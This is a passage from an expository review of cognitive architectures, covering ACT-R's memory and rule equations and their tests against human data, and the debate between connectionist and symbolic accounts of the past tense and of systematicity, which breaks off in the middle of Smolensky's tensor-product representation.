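Soar's very low score means little, because that version had about 20 hand-written rules and could not learn. The improvement over the language model is small but appears in all three datasets. Soar usually derives a rule's conditions from the steps that produced the answer, as it did with the jugs, but here the conditions come from the reasons the language model gave, which may not be what produced its choice. Hu and colleagues give a simplified version of one such rule, which proposes a film if it belongs to a genre the user likes. Soar learned the rule from a tie between several films, but if the user likes cyberpunk and two of the next candidates are cyberpunk, the rule will propose both.

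## ACT-R: rules guided by numerical activation

Soar began as a system of rules and gained most of its numerical mechanisms later. John Anderson, also at Carnegie Mellon, has combined rules and numbers since 1976 in a series of theories. The current one is ACT-R, short for "adaptive control of thought–rational". In ACT-R, rules act on symbols, and numbers determine which facts come to mind and which rule fires. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) calls ACT-R "arguably the most successful cognitive architecture in existence". Psychologists have used it to model people learning algebra, controlling air traffic, and driving while talking on a phone.

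### Modules, buffers and the 50-millisecond cycle

*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes ACT-R as a set of modules that work in parallel. A visual module finds and identifies objects, a manual module controls the hands, a declarative module stores facts, and a goal module tracks what the person is trying to do. Later versions add an imaginal module, which holds the current state of a problem, such as a half-solved equation.

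Each module has a buffer that can hold one memory item. An item is a small structure with labeled slots. The item for 8 + 4 = 12, for example, has a slot for each of the three numbers. Production rules can match only what is in the buffers. The declarative module may search thousands of facts at once, but the rules can use only the one fact it returns.

In each cycle, ACT-R compares its rules with the buffers, selects one matching rule, and carries it out, which changes the buffers for the next cycle. A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Soar fires many rules in parallel before selecting an operator, whereas ACT-R decides by selecting a single rule.

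*A central circuit of the mind* (Anderson, Fincham and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the cycle with the equation 7x + 3 = 38. The visual module encodes the "+ 3". One rule sets the goal of removing it, and another requests the answer to 8 − 3 from the declarative module. When the answer, 5, arrives in the retrieval buffer, a further rule changes the imagined equation to 7x = 35. Similar steps remove the 7, and a rule then makes the hand press the 5 key.

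Experimenters can test ACT-R's limit of one rule at a time by having people do two tasks at once. In a 1997 experiment, people took 445 milliseconds on average to say whether a tone was low, middle or high, and 279 to press a key showing where a mark had appeared. When the tone and the mark arrived together, the times were 456 and 283, so people did both tasks at once with almost no delay. The ACT-R model can account for this despite its single bottleneck, because a position takes less time to detect than a tone, and the rule for the key press has already fired when the rule for the spoken answer becomes ready. Under the model, well-practiced tasks that use different senses and different movements should delay each other by 50 milliseconds at most. Later experimenters did find small delays, probably 20 to 40 milliseconds, and still disagree about whether a bottleneck causes them.

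### What makes a fact come to mind

Every memory item has an activation, a number that determines how likely ACT-R is to retrieve it and how fast. One part of it, the base level, depends on the item's history:

*B* = ln(*t*₁^(−*d*) + *t*₂^(−*d*) + … + *t*ₙ^(−*d*))

Here *B* is the base-level activation, ln is the natural logarithm, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the seconds elapsed since each of the person's *n* encounters with the item, and *d* is the rate of decay, which modelers nearly always set at 0.5. Each encounter adds to the activation, but its contribution shrinks with time. The formula came from a study by Anderson and Lael Schooler of how often things recur in the world. They found that an item's past pattern of appearances predicts the odds of needing it again in roughly this way. The "R" in ACT-R stands for "rational" because a memory that follows the formula keeps the items a person is likely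 to need easy to retrieve.

Suppose somebody read the sentence "The hippie is in the park" 100, 25 and 4 seconds ago. With *d* at 0.5, each meeting contributes one divided by the square root of its age, which gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The sum is 0.8, and its logarithm is about −0.22. The time to retrieve an item is

*T* = *F* × e^(−*A*)

where *T* is the time, *A* is the item's total activation, e is about 2.718, and *F* is the latency factor, which sets the scale. If *F* is 1 second and nothing else adds to the activation, retrieval takes about 1.25 seconds. If the person had also rehearsed the sentence 1 second ago, that would add 1 to the sum. Activation would rise to 0.59, and the time would fall to about 0.56 seconds. The benefit fades, however. A minute later the retrieval would take 2.27 seconds with the rehearsal and 3.20 without it.

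The other part of activation comes from the current context:

*A* = *B* + *W*₁*S*₁ + *W*₂*S*₂ + …

Each term stands for one cue, such as the word "hippie" in a question. *W* is the attention the cue gets, which ACT-R sets at 1 divided by the number of cues. *S* is the strength of the link between the cue and the item, which equals a constant, often about 2, minus ln(fan). The fan is the number of facts connected with the cue, so each link is weaker if the person knows three facts about hippies than if they know only one.

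Activation also varies randomly from moment to moment, so retrieval is a matter of probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − *A*)/*s*))

*P* is the chance of retrieving the item, τ (tau) is the threshold it must reach, and *s* is the amount of noise, typically 0.4. Anderson and three collaborators found that across many models *F* is roughly 0.35 × e^τ, so an item right at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds to retrieve. Setting *F* to 1 second gives a τ of about 1.05. The table applies this to the sentence about the hippie.

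| Situation | Activation | Chance of retrieval | Time if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three meetings, no cues | −0.22 | 4% | 1.25 s |
| The same, plus a rehearsal 1 second ago | 0.59 | 24% | 0.56 s |
| Three meetings, two cues with one fact each | 1.78 | 86% | 0.17 s |
| Three meetings, two cues with three facts each | 0.68 | 28% | 0.51 s |

Without cues, this person would hardly ever recall the sentence. The words "hippie" and "park" help far more than the rehearsal does, but most of their advantage disappears if each is linked to three facts.

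### Choosing rules and building new ones

Rules have a number of their own, called utility. In the 2004 version it is

*U* = *PG* − *C*

where *P* is now the estimated chance that using the rule will lead to the goal, *G* is the value of the goal, and *C* is the expected cost, usually in time. Utilities are noisy too. If several rules match, the chance of selecting a rule with utility *U* is e^(*U*/*k*) divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the matching rules, with *k* standing for the noise.

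In a 1964 experiment, people guessed which of two buttons would light up, and one lit up 90 percent of the time. The ACT-R model of this task has a rule for each button, with equal costs. Each rule starts as if it had already succeeded once and failed once, so its estimated chance of success is 1/2, and one real success raises that to 2/3. With enough experience the two estimates approach 0.9 and 0.1. Anderson and colleagues had to estimate only the ratio of *G* to *k*, which was 2.25. Multiplying the difference between the two estimates, 0.8, by 2.25 gives 1.8, and 1/(1 + e^(−1.8)) is 0.86, so the model ends up choosing the better button 86 percent of the time. People tend to match the frequencies, although they would be right more often if they always chose the better button.

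ACT-R has since replaced this formula. *Introduction to ACT R*, a set of course notes, gives the current formula for a rule's new utility as *U* + *a*(*R* − Δ*t* − *U*), where *U* is the rule's current utility, *a* is the learning rate, *R* is a reward, and Δ*t* is the time since the rule fired. If a rule with utility 3 fired 2 seconds before a reward of 10, and *a* is 0.2, its utility rises to 4. Soar adjusts its expected rewards in a similar way. According to the notes, however, there is "no strong theory or evidence for any particular RL [reinforcement learning] system".

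ACT-R also makes new rules by merging two that fire in succession. Suppose a person has memorized that "vanilla" goes with 7. At first, one rule requests the number from memory and another types it. The merged rule types 7 whenever the word is "vanilla", with no retrieval. It takes over gradually, because its estimated chance of success starts at zero and moves 5 percent of the way toward the older rule's each time ACT-R creates it again. It needs about 14 repetitions to get halfway. Soar uses a new rule as soon as it has learned it, but Laird reports that researchers who wanted Soar to learn as slowly as people do had to change it to require repetition as well.

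### Three tests against people

Peter Pirolli and Anderson had people spend ten days practicing recognizing sentences like the one about the hippie. Each person and each place appeared in either one sentence or three. People got faster with practice, and they were slower when the person and place appeared in more sentences. In the model, a sentence whose person and place each appear in three sentences has an activation lower by (2/3) × ln 3, or about 0.73, than one whose person and place each appear once, because "hippie" and "park" each get a third of the attention. Retrieving it should therefore always take about twice as long, so the gap in milliseconds should shrink with practice without disappearing, and it did.

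The predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986. Anderson and colleagues estimated two numbers, 597 milliseconds for reading and responding and a latency factor of 890, but neither affects the correlation, which depends only on the shape of the curves. The decay rate and attention weights, which they had fixed in advance, determine that shape. A high correlation is easy to get when all the times fall with practice, so the shrinking gap is better evidence.

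In a harder, applied test, 16 people learned a simplified version of a US Navy radar job, in which an operator clicks on unidentified aircraft, collects information about them and enters their identity with a sequence of keys. Over two days, each person did 20 six-minute rounds. Each round had 32 aircraft that could be identified, and people identified an average of 12.1 in the first round and 30.4 in the last.

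The model started with a simplified text version of the same instructions and a set of general rules for following instructions. At first, it needed 1.738 seconds between the last two key presses, during which it looked up the next instruction, tried and failed to retrieve the location of the "save" label from memory, searched the menu and read the label. By the end it needed 0.300 seconds, about as fast as a finger can return and strike again. Rule merging and memory for the menu both contributed substantially to the speedup. The researchers estimated only two numbers, the retrieval threshold and the 200 milliseconds needed to understand a label, and the model's times stayed reasonably close to people's throughout.

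The comparison of eye movements was less complete, because about half of people's eye movements went to places on the screen with no information, or off the screen. The model never looks there, so the researchers compared only the rest. Still, this work comes closer than most to Newell's third remedy, a program that works out its own method from the instructions.

The last test used brain scans. When a part of the brain works harder, the oxygen in its blood changes, and this change peaks four to five seconds later. An ACT-R model of a task specifies when each module is busy, so researchers can calculate the signal that should follow:

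*B*(*t*) = ∫ *D*(*x*) *H*(*t* − *x*) d*x*, from 0 to *t*

Here *B*(*t*) is the predicted signal at time *t*, *D*(*x*) is the chance that the module was busy at time *x*, and *H* is the delayed rise and fall that a moment of activity produces. Fitting the exact curve requires estimating three numbers for each brain region. Even before this fitting, the model determines which conditions should produce a bigger or later signal.

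In a study that Anderson and colleagues reviewed in 2008, children aged 11 to 14 learned to solve equations over six days, with private tutoring on the first. Some equations needed no steps, such as 1x + 0 = 4, while others needed one or two. By the end, two-step equations took about as long as one-step equations had at the start. The children solved equations in a scanner early in the practice and again at the end. The region matched with retrieval, in the lower side of the frontal lobe, hardly responded to equations with no steps, as expected, since they required almost no retrieval. The region matched with the goal module, in the middle of the frontal lobe, responded more to harder equations but did not change with practice, because the strategy stayed the same. Each of the four modules fit its own region better than the other regions.

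The procedural module's predictions matched brain activity less well. ACT-R places this module in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and the researchers expected activity there to follow the number of rules firing. In an earlier experiment with adults and made-up algebra, one of these structures, the caudate nucleus, was active on the first day but not on the fifth, with no clear difference between hard and easy problems. The model fires rules at a nearly constant rate, so it predicts no rise in activity. In longer tasks, the caudate is most active at the boundaries between parts of the task, which the number of rules does not predict either.

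The successful matches also deserve some caution, because brain scans helped shape the theory they are used to test. The 2004 article placed the goal buffer in a different frontal region, and the group separated the goal and imaginal modules partly because of brain scans. Anderson and colleagues also conceded in 2004 that the idea of all neural processing passing through the basal ganglia "is simply false", because regions of the cortex connect directly with one another.

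### Are the fits too easy?

Schultheis, in *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures*, counted about 50 adjustable settings in ACT-R, only a few of which have recommended values. Schultheis's more serious criticism is that modelers have too much freedom in writing rules. If people are slower in condition A than in condition B, but a modeler could just as easily write ACT-R rules that make B slower, the architecture does not explain the difference. To show how few constraints ACT-R imposes, Schultheis used it to build a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, with memory items as the tape and rules as the control unit. Schultheis concluded that ACT-R can compute any computable function.

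The proof is sound, but it is about what ACT-R can compute, and most of ACT-R's predictions are about how long people take and what errors they make. Schultheis's machine needs four rules in sequence for each elementary step. Each rule takes 50 milliseconds, so a step takes at least 200 milliseconds, and rewriting the rules cannot make them fire faster. The architecture therefore excludes some results, such as very fast responses that need many decisions. But it does much less to prevent what the complaint was about, a modeler adding a few unnecessary rules to condition B.

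Anderson and colleagues accepted the part about settings. They denied that fitting allows a model to match any data, but agreed that the best answer was to stop estimating numbers and predict results in advance. In their own article, the decay rate and cycle time stayed the same throughout, and each behavioral test needed only one or two estimates. But the setting for how strongly a rule's starting estimate resists new evidence was 2 in the button experiment and 10 in the radar task, although they presented both values as standard. Other researchers have looked for ways to measure the settings separately. *Capturing Dynamic Performance in a Cognitive Model* (Velde, 2022) maps ACT-R's memory onto a standard mathematical model of choices and response times, so that a researcher can estimate one person's settings without building a complete ACT-R model.

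The objection therefore applies more to some results than to others. In the sentence experiment, the rules hardly matter and the fit depends almost entirely on the memory equations, so it supports those equations. In a model of a long task with rules written for that task, a good fit may owe more to the modeler's skill than to the architecture. The radar model is the best reply to the objection because its method came from the instructions, but the researchers had rewritten those instructions in a form the model could use and assumed that it never forgot them.

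### Is the numerical layer a neural network?

ACT-R's numerical side looks connectionist at first, because activation spreads along weighted links and learning gradually changes the strength of items. Its formula for choosing between rules also has the same mathematical form as the one that divides attention in a language model.

ACT-R's resemblance to a neural network is mostly statistical. In ACT-R a fact is a symbolic structure, and its activation is a single number that estimates how likely the person is to need it. Setting the activation of 8 + 4 = 12 to zero would not change what the item means, whereas in a network with distributed representations the numbers are the content. ACT-R sets the strength of a link by counting facts, but a network would learn it by correcting errors. Laird calls such numbers "metadata" (data about data) and avoids the usual word "subsymbolic" because it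 can suggest a network that implements the symbols. In both Soar and ACT-R, rules can neither read these numbers nor change them directly.

Engineers have also used ACT-R's memory equations without its rules. *Beyond the past* (2025) uses them to predict which songs a listener will return to, based on how recently and often the listener played each one and which songs they tend to play together. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) ranks a language model's stored memories with a similar formula, which it describes as an engineering approximation that makes no claim about how people think. The numerical layer would be harder to separate from the symbols if it were a network that produced them.

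ACT-R could still run on a neural network. In 1993 Christian Lebiere and Anderson built ACT-RN, in which each memory item is a pattern of connections between groups of units and each rule is a unit that opens a path between them. The network handled variable binding without explicit variables by copying a number from the goal to memory and back. This makes it more plausible that a brain could implement ACT-R, but the network did not learn its structure, which the designers chose.

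### Translating between ACT-R and Soar

Although ACT-R and Soar have much in common, Laird wrote in 2022 that models could not be converted automatically from one to the other. His main reason was that ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of small buffers, while Soar's has no limit. An ACT-R model often has to store an intermediate result in long-term memory and retrieve it later, while a Soar program keeps it in working memory.

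In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to translate programs between the two architectures. They wrote a simple counting program in each and asked versions 3.5 and 4o to translate it into the other, with six attempts in each direction. Experts reviewed each result and told ChatGPT about errors such as a missing condition or an invented buffer. The reported rate of initial syntax errors was 67 percent from ACT-R to Soar and 72 percent from Soar to ACT-R. All the translations eventually worked, after an average of 2.5 and 2.2 rounds of correction, respectively.

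These numbers are rough. The 72 percent rate must count something other than failed attempts, since no whole number of failures out of six gives that figure, and Ganeriwala and colleagues describe their evaluation as mainly qualitative. The ChatGPT versions were also old by late 2026, so newer models might well need less help. The experts' corrections are more informative. Soar detects an impasse automatically, but the ACT-R version needed extra rules to do this. In translations from ACT-R to Soar, a rule that checks several buffers at once often had to become a sequence of operators.

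A translation passed if it ran, kept the logic of the task and counted correctly. These criteria test the symbolic half of a model but not its timing. If one ACT-R rule becomes three Soar operators, a step that took 50 milliseconds takes about 150. The two programs would count equally well but predict different response times for people, so to a psychologist they would be different theories of how people count.

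## The dispute over whether networks can explain structured thought

Soar and ACT-R come with rules and variables built in. Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network for forming English past tenses had neither, yet it gave the correct "-ed" form for most of the new regular verbs they tried. Psychologists had taken the ability to form the past tense of new verbs as good evidence that speakers know a rule. In a 1958 study, Jean Berko taught children invented verbs such as "rick" and asked for the past tense. Children often said "ricked", a word they could not have heard before.

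Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, accepted that rules describe such behavior well, but denied that the mind has to contain them. They borrowed the example of a honeycomb, whose regular cells can be described by a simple rule. The cells form because balls of wax press against one another, and the wax doesn't contain the rule.

### A network that learned "-ed"

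Children usually learn the past tense in three overlapping stages. At first they use a few common verbs correctly, most of them irregular, such as "came" and "went". Then they start adding the regular ending to verbs they used to get right, and say "comed" or "camed". Over several years the correct irregular forms return, while children keep using "-ed" for new verbs. The errors in the second stage make it look as if the child has discovered a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to reproduce these errors in a network that had only connection weights and no explicit rules.

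The network received the sounds of a verb's basic form and had to produce the sounds of its past tense. A set of active units has no order, so one unit per sound would not distinguish "pit" from "tip". Rumelhart and McClelland therefore coded each sound together with its two neighbors, so "came" became boundary-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-boundary. English has about 35 sounds by their count, which gives 42,875 possible triples, and connecting every input triple to every output triple would take nearly two billion weights. To reduce that number, they used 460 units that each responded to a more general pattern. One unit, for example, came on whenever a vowel stood between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, as in both "came" and "date". Each triple turned on 16 units. They also turned on many units that nearly matched, so that learning about one verb would affect similar ones.

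Each of the 460 input units connected directly to each of the 460 output units, which made 211,600 weights. There were no intermediate units, and the learning rule was essentially Rosenblatt's from around 1960. The main addition was randomness in whether an output unit fired. The probability depended on how far the unit's total input exceeded its threshold, by the same formula that gives the chance of retrieving a fact in ACT-R. Rumelhart and McClelland set the noise at 200, so a unit whose input was 200 above its threshold fired 73 percent of the time. The randomness slowed learning, which gave the regular verbs longer to interfere with the irregular ones.

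Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. As soon as they added the new verbs, the network got worse at the irregular verbs it had already learned. For about 20 passes it favored forms like "gived" over "gave". Its performance on these verbs then recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

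Rumelhart and McClelland used a smaller network to show why this happens. It has eight input units and eight output units, and each input turns on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular pattern is to copy the first two and switch the last, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. Of the 18 possible inputs, 17 follow this pattern, and the exception, 1-4-7, stays the same. They first trained the network on the exception and one regular case, 20 times each, after which each output unit was right nearly 90 percent of the time. Then they trained it on all 18. Each pass now pushed the weights toward switching 17 times and against it once, and after ten passes the network was switching the exception too. Once it made few mistakes on the regular cases, those cases no longer changed the weights much, and the network slowly learned the exception. After 500 passes it got nearly everything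 right.

Some of the larger network's errors matched children's in ways that Rumelhart and McClelland had not planned. Both preschoolers and the network tended to leave a verb unchanged if it already ended in "t" or "d". Early in training, the network mostly added "-ed" to the basic form, as in "comed", but forms like "camed" became more common later, as they do in older children.

The final test used 86 verbs that the network had never seen. It had to choose among a very large number of possible sound sequences, a procedure so slow that using it throughout training would have taken more than three years of computer time. Each candidate form received a strength between 0 and 1, and Rumelhart and McClelland counted any form that reached 0.2 as a response. These are the results for the 72 regular verbs:

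| Responses | Verbs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 | |
| The correct form and at least one wrong one | 12 | "mailed" and "membled"; "kidded" and "kid" |
| Only wrong forms | 6 | "slept" for "slip"; "typted" for "type" |
| None | 6 | "jump", "soak", "glare" |

The other 14 verbs were irregular. The network produced both the correct past tense and a regular form for two of them ("wept" and "weeped", "clung" and "clinged"), but only regular forms, such as "catched" and "digged", for most of the others. Rumelhart and McClelland did not think these results were much worse than a child's, because Berko's kindergarten and first-grade children had given the regular form for invented verbs only 51 percent of the time.

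### Pinker and Prince's objections

In 1988, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a very long reply, *On Language and Connectionism*. They admired the model for being precise enough to test, but argued that it was wrong about nearly everything it was supposed to explain.

Several of their objections concern the coding. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight). Both break down into the same set of triples, so the network could not have distinguished them. "Silt" and "slit", which sound alike to a person, have no triples in common. The network could also learn to reverse the sounds of every word as easily as to copy them, though no known language forms words by reversal.

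The network represented verbs only by their sounds, so it could not learn that the past tense of "ring" is "rang" and that of "wring" is "wrung". It also could not explain why a baseball player "flied out" rather than "flew out". Pinker and Prince argued that irregular forms belong to verb roots. The baseball verb comes from the noun "fly", and verbs made from nouns take the regular ending, whatever they sound like.

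Their most general objection was that the network had no variable for "stem", the basic form of a verb. The regular rule says to add the ending to a stem, and a speaker who knows it can apply it to a verb unlike any other. The network had only connections from particular sound features to other sound features. If a new verb shared too few features with the training verbs, or shared them with verbs that supported conflicting answers, the network would produce no strong answer. Pinker and Prince thought this probably explained some of the failures, such as the lack of any response to "soak". They counted 24 of the 72 regular verbs as errors, a failure rate of a third. For 12 of those verbs the correct form also reached the threshold, and if they are not counted as errors, the rate falls to a sixth. Even a sixth is far too high for an adult, and the network had been trained on 336 regular verbs.

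The most damaging objection to the network as an account of how children learn concerned the dip in accuracy. The network began making errors just when the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20 percent to 80 percent. Pinker and Prince checked the vocabularies of several children whose speech researchers had recorded over long periods, and found that about half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage. Plurals were further evidence that children make such errors without a sudden increase in regular forms. Most common nouns are regular from the start, so a child never meets a sudden increase in regular plurals, yet one boy, Adam, said "feet" nine times before he first said "foots".

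Pinker and Prince proposed that people memorize irregular forms and produce regular ones by rule, with a memorized form blocking the rule. They also showed that a symbolic learner can go through a dip in accuracy on irregular verbs. In their sketch, the learner forms candidate rules from the verbs it meets. Each rule gains strength with every verb that fits it, and its score for a verb is its strength multiplied by how well it matches that verb. For example, if a rule based only on "speak/spoke" has a strength of 1 and a match of 0.75, it scores 0.75. If the "-ed" rule has a strength of 2 and a match of 0.2, it scores 0.4, so the learner says "spoke". Two more regular verbs raise the "-ed" rule's strength to 4 and its score to 0.8, and the learner switches to "speaked". The dip therefore comes from competition between patterns whose strength depends on frequency, which can happen in both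 symbolic learners and networks. But the sketch, like the network, depends on accumulating regular examples, and Pinker and Prince did not think it explained children's errors. They suspected that children start making these errors when they work out which past forms belong to which verbs.

### The rematch with newer networks

Some of these objections apply only to the 1986 design. A modern network can read a word one sound at a time, in order, so it doesn't need triples, and a designer could let it distinguish "ring" from "wring" by also giving it their meanings. Pinker and Prince wrote, in a reply to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, that they had never claimed such networks could not learn the past tense in principle. They were asking whether people learn it that way.

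Kirov and Cotterell reopened the question in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) with a network that reads a verb's basic form in sequence and then writes out its past tense in sequence. According to *How do we get there?* (2022), the network was almost perfect on unseen regular verbs but got 28.6 percent of unseen irregular verbs right. The low score on irregular verbs is not a serious failing, since nobody who had never heard "went" could guess it from "go". Kirov and Cotterell concluded that such a network could serve as a model of human cognition.

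Invented verbs are a better test, because neither people nor networks can have memorized their past tenses. Corkery and colleagues compared people's answers with a network's in *Are we there yet?* (2019). The network matched people less well than Kirov and Cotterell's results had implied, and less well than a much older rule-based model did. For four of the invented verbs, or 7 percent, the network consistently preferred an irregular past tense, whereas people nearly always prefer the regular one.

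Researchers have since repeated the exercise in Spanish with transformers, the design behind language models. Some Spanish verbs have an irregular stem that appears only in a particular set of forms, such as "pongo" and "ponga" from "poner" (to put). An earlier experiment had given 107 native speakers two forms of each of 15 invented verbs, with stems such as "bus-" in one and "but-" in the other, and asked for a third form. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) gave several transformers the same task and found that they learned the irregular pattern, but none extended it to new verbs as people do. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) found that chatbots' success at inflecting invented words depends more on how many people speak the language than on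 how complicated its grammar is. This suggests that they need a great deal of text to learn such patterns, since larger communities presumably write more.

People do not use rules quite as Pinker and Prince described, either. McClelland and Patterson, defending the network approach, compared the two theories' predictions about regular endings. If people use a rule, they should learn it suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning. In fact, people learn the endings gradually, and both sound and meaning affect how they use them. This counts against an all-or-nothing rule, though people would also gradually learn rules that gain strength with each example, like those in Pinker and Prince's sketch. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, wrote that it was not clear who had won. They did think the network had changed the study of language, because researchers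 now pay much more attention to how the statistics of language affect learning.

The newer networks show that a machine without built-in rules can master the regular past tense. Most of the evidence suggests that the networks tested so far don't do this the way people do, but it doesn't rule out a network that matches people better.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a broader argument in 1988, one that would apply even to a network that got every verb right. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, set it out roughly as follows:

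1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". There are no people who understand one and are baffled by the other, and a theory of the mind should explain why.
2. Symbol systems predict this by default. A symbol system represents the first sentence as a structure, I(a, b, c), in which I stands for introducing and the letters for the three people. It can build this only by having the parts and a way of putting them together, and those are all it needs to build I(b, c, a). Its inferences are systematic for the same reason. A process that replaces the first name with "someone", to get "Someone introduced Bill to Claire", works whatever the name is.
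3. Networks do not predict it. A network can respond correctly to "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" without representing Ann, Bill, Claire and introducing as separate parts. Nothing in the general idea of a network guarantees that it can then represent the other sentence.
4. A network could still be wired up to act as a symbol system. In that case, the symbol system would explain why thought is systematic, and the network would explain only how the brain runs it. In terms of Marr's levels, networks would belong to the implementation.

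The third step is the one connectionists had to answer, and Fodor and Pylyshyn supported it with examples, which von der Malsburg (2023) reviews in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism*. If a thought is a set of active units, the set "John, loves, Mary" also fits "Mary loves John". Separate units for John-as-lover and Mary-as-loved avoid this, but then Mary-as-lover and Mary-as-loved are different units, and what the network learns about one need not carry over to the other. More general labels, such as John-as-agent, fail when there are two thoughts at once, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A unit for each whole sentence would remove the ambiguity, but 1,000 people and ten relations would require ten million units. This is the problem of variable binding again, and it resembles Minsky's example of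 the red square beside a green circle.

### Doing it and explaining it

Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that a network's success on sentences like these would not explain why every human mind has the same ability. Goodale and Mascarenhas insist that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not predict that networks would fail, since the two expected networks to be able to implement symbol systems.

Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language that has only four sentences, such as "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bill", "Bill sees Ann" and "Bill sees Bill". A network could store them as a list of four unanalyzed items, which would probably be the most efficient method, and its behavior would be perfectly systematic. But a list could just as easily contain only three of the sentences, or one, and there are 16 possible lists, counting the empty one. If every speaker turns out to have all four sentences,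 the theory that they store a list leaves that as a coincidence, while the theory that they have two names, one verb, and a rule that any name can go on either side of the verb predicts it. The brain might still use the list, but Goodale and Mascarenhas would then want a more abstract level of description that explains why the list is always complete.

The point is sound, so a good test score cannot by itself answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. But the explanation need not be a fixed symbolic architecture. A list can cover four sentences but not a real language, in which most sentences are new to the listener. Having to cope with new sentences may push a learner to treat "Ann" the same way on both sides of the verb, because that is the simplest way to get them right. If someone could show that a certain kind of network, trained on ordinary experience, always ends up doing this, learning would explain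 the systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas say that network theories have so far managed it only with mathematical ingenuity and strong restrictions on the design. They were responding to a claim that special training had solved the problem, and they dispute that the trained network even behaved systematically.

### Do people and symbols live up to the standard?

One reply is that people are less systematic than the argument assumes, so a network should not have to be more systematic than they are. Hardly anyone understands "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" on first hearing, though "The rat the cat bit died" follows the same pattern and is easier. Swapping the nouns in "Ann drank the tea" produces "The tea drank Ann", which is nonsense.

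Defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn can answer both examples. "The tea drank Ann" strikes people as absurd only because they understand what it says. The sentence about the rat overloads working memory, but most people can work it out with pencil and paper. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue more generally that a faculty may be systematic even if people's use of it does not always look systematic. For example, someone who once had a bad experience with a man called Bill may well react differently to a sentence about him. This defence is reasonable, but it could excuse any failure unless there is independent evidence that something other than the faculty is responsible, such as an improvement when people have more time. Networks' failures should be excused on the same terms.

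A different reply is that symbol systems don't have to be systematic either, and are so only if their designers stipulate it. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit in a footnote that a symbol system can have a rule that allows only Ann to introduce people and only Bill and Claire to be introduced. Such a system represents "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". They answer that this rule is more complicated than one that lets any name go anywhere, so somebody would have to justify the complication. This is all they mean by systematic "by default". They also mention that Phillips and Wilson (2014) found the argument from default unsatisfying and tried to replace it with a stricter one from category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them.

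This reply weakens the argument but does not defeat it. An unrestricted rule is shorter in the usual notation of logic, but a theory's simplicity depends partly on the notation, and evolution need not favor rules that are short to write down. Real grammars also contain many restrictions. English allows "she saw him" but not "him saw she", and no one concludes that English speakers lack rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn can still say that their opponents in 1988 had no comparable default.

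Von der Malsburg raises a related objection about where symbols and rules come from. To treat "John loves Mary" and "Peter hates Carl" as the same kind of sentence, a system has to recognize that John and Peter are people and that loving and hating are relations between people. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples, readers supply this knowledge. A working symbol system would need rules that contain it, and von der Malsburg complains that their article offers "not a single word" on how rules arise. The complaint is fair, because although Soar can learn rules, it does so only by working through problems with the rules and knowledge it already has. Connectionists at least had a theory of learning, though it did not yet produce the right structures.

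### Smolensky's answer

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who had worked with Rumelhart and McClelland, accepted the challenge but rejected the conclusion. He proposed a "subsymbolic" level of description between nerve cells and symbols. Units at this level stand for features much finer than the concept of a cup or the word "John", so each concept has a distributed representation. In this view, rules and symbols describe the network approximately, as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

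Smolensky accepted that people also follow explicit rules when they reason consciously and deliberately, but thought networks were the right account of intuition. Pinker and Prince objected that English speakers follow rules that nobody taught them and few could state. The past-tense ending sounds like "t" in "walked", "d" in "jogged" and "id" in "patted", and speakers get this right for new words without thinking about it. Smolensky could reply that the network follows these regularities without storing them as rules.

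Goodale and Mascarenhas write that Smolensky "wholeheartedly" accepted that symbol systems get systematicity almost for free and that networks need ingenuity to achieve it. His ingenious device was the tensor product, a way of attaching an item to a role by multiplication. Suppose each item, or filler, is a short list of numbers:

- John = (1, 2)
- Mary = (3, 1)
- the role of lover = (1, 0)
- the role of loved = (0, 1)

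Adding the two people's lists gives (4, 3) regardless of who loves whom, so addition alone doesn't record their roles. The tensor product multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and puts the results in a matrix, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. The matrix for John as lover has 1 × 1 and 1 × 0 in its top row, and 2 × 1 and 2 × 0 in its bottom row. To represent the whole sentence, the network adds the matrix for the lover to the matrix for the loved.

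| Sentence | Row | Lover's matrix | Loved one's matrix | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | top | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | 1, 3 |
| | bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Mary loves John | top | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 1 |
| | bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 2 |

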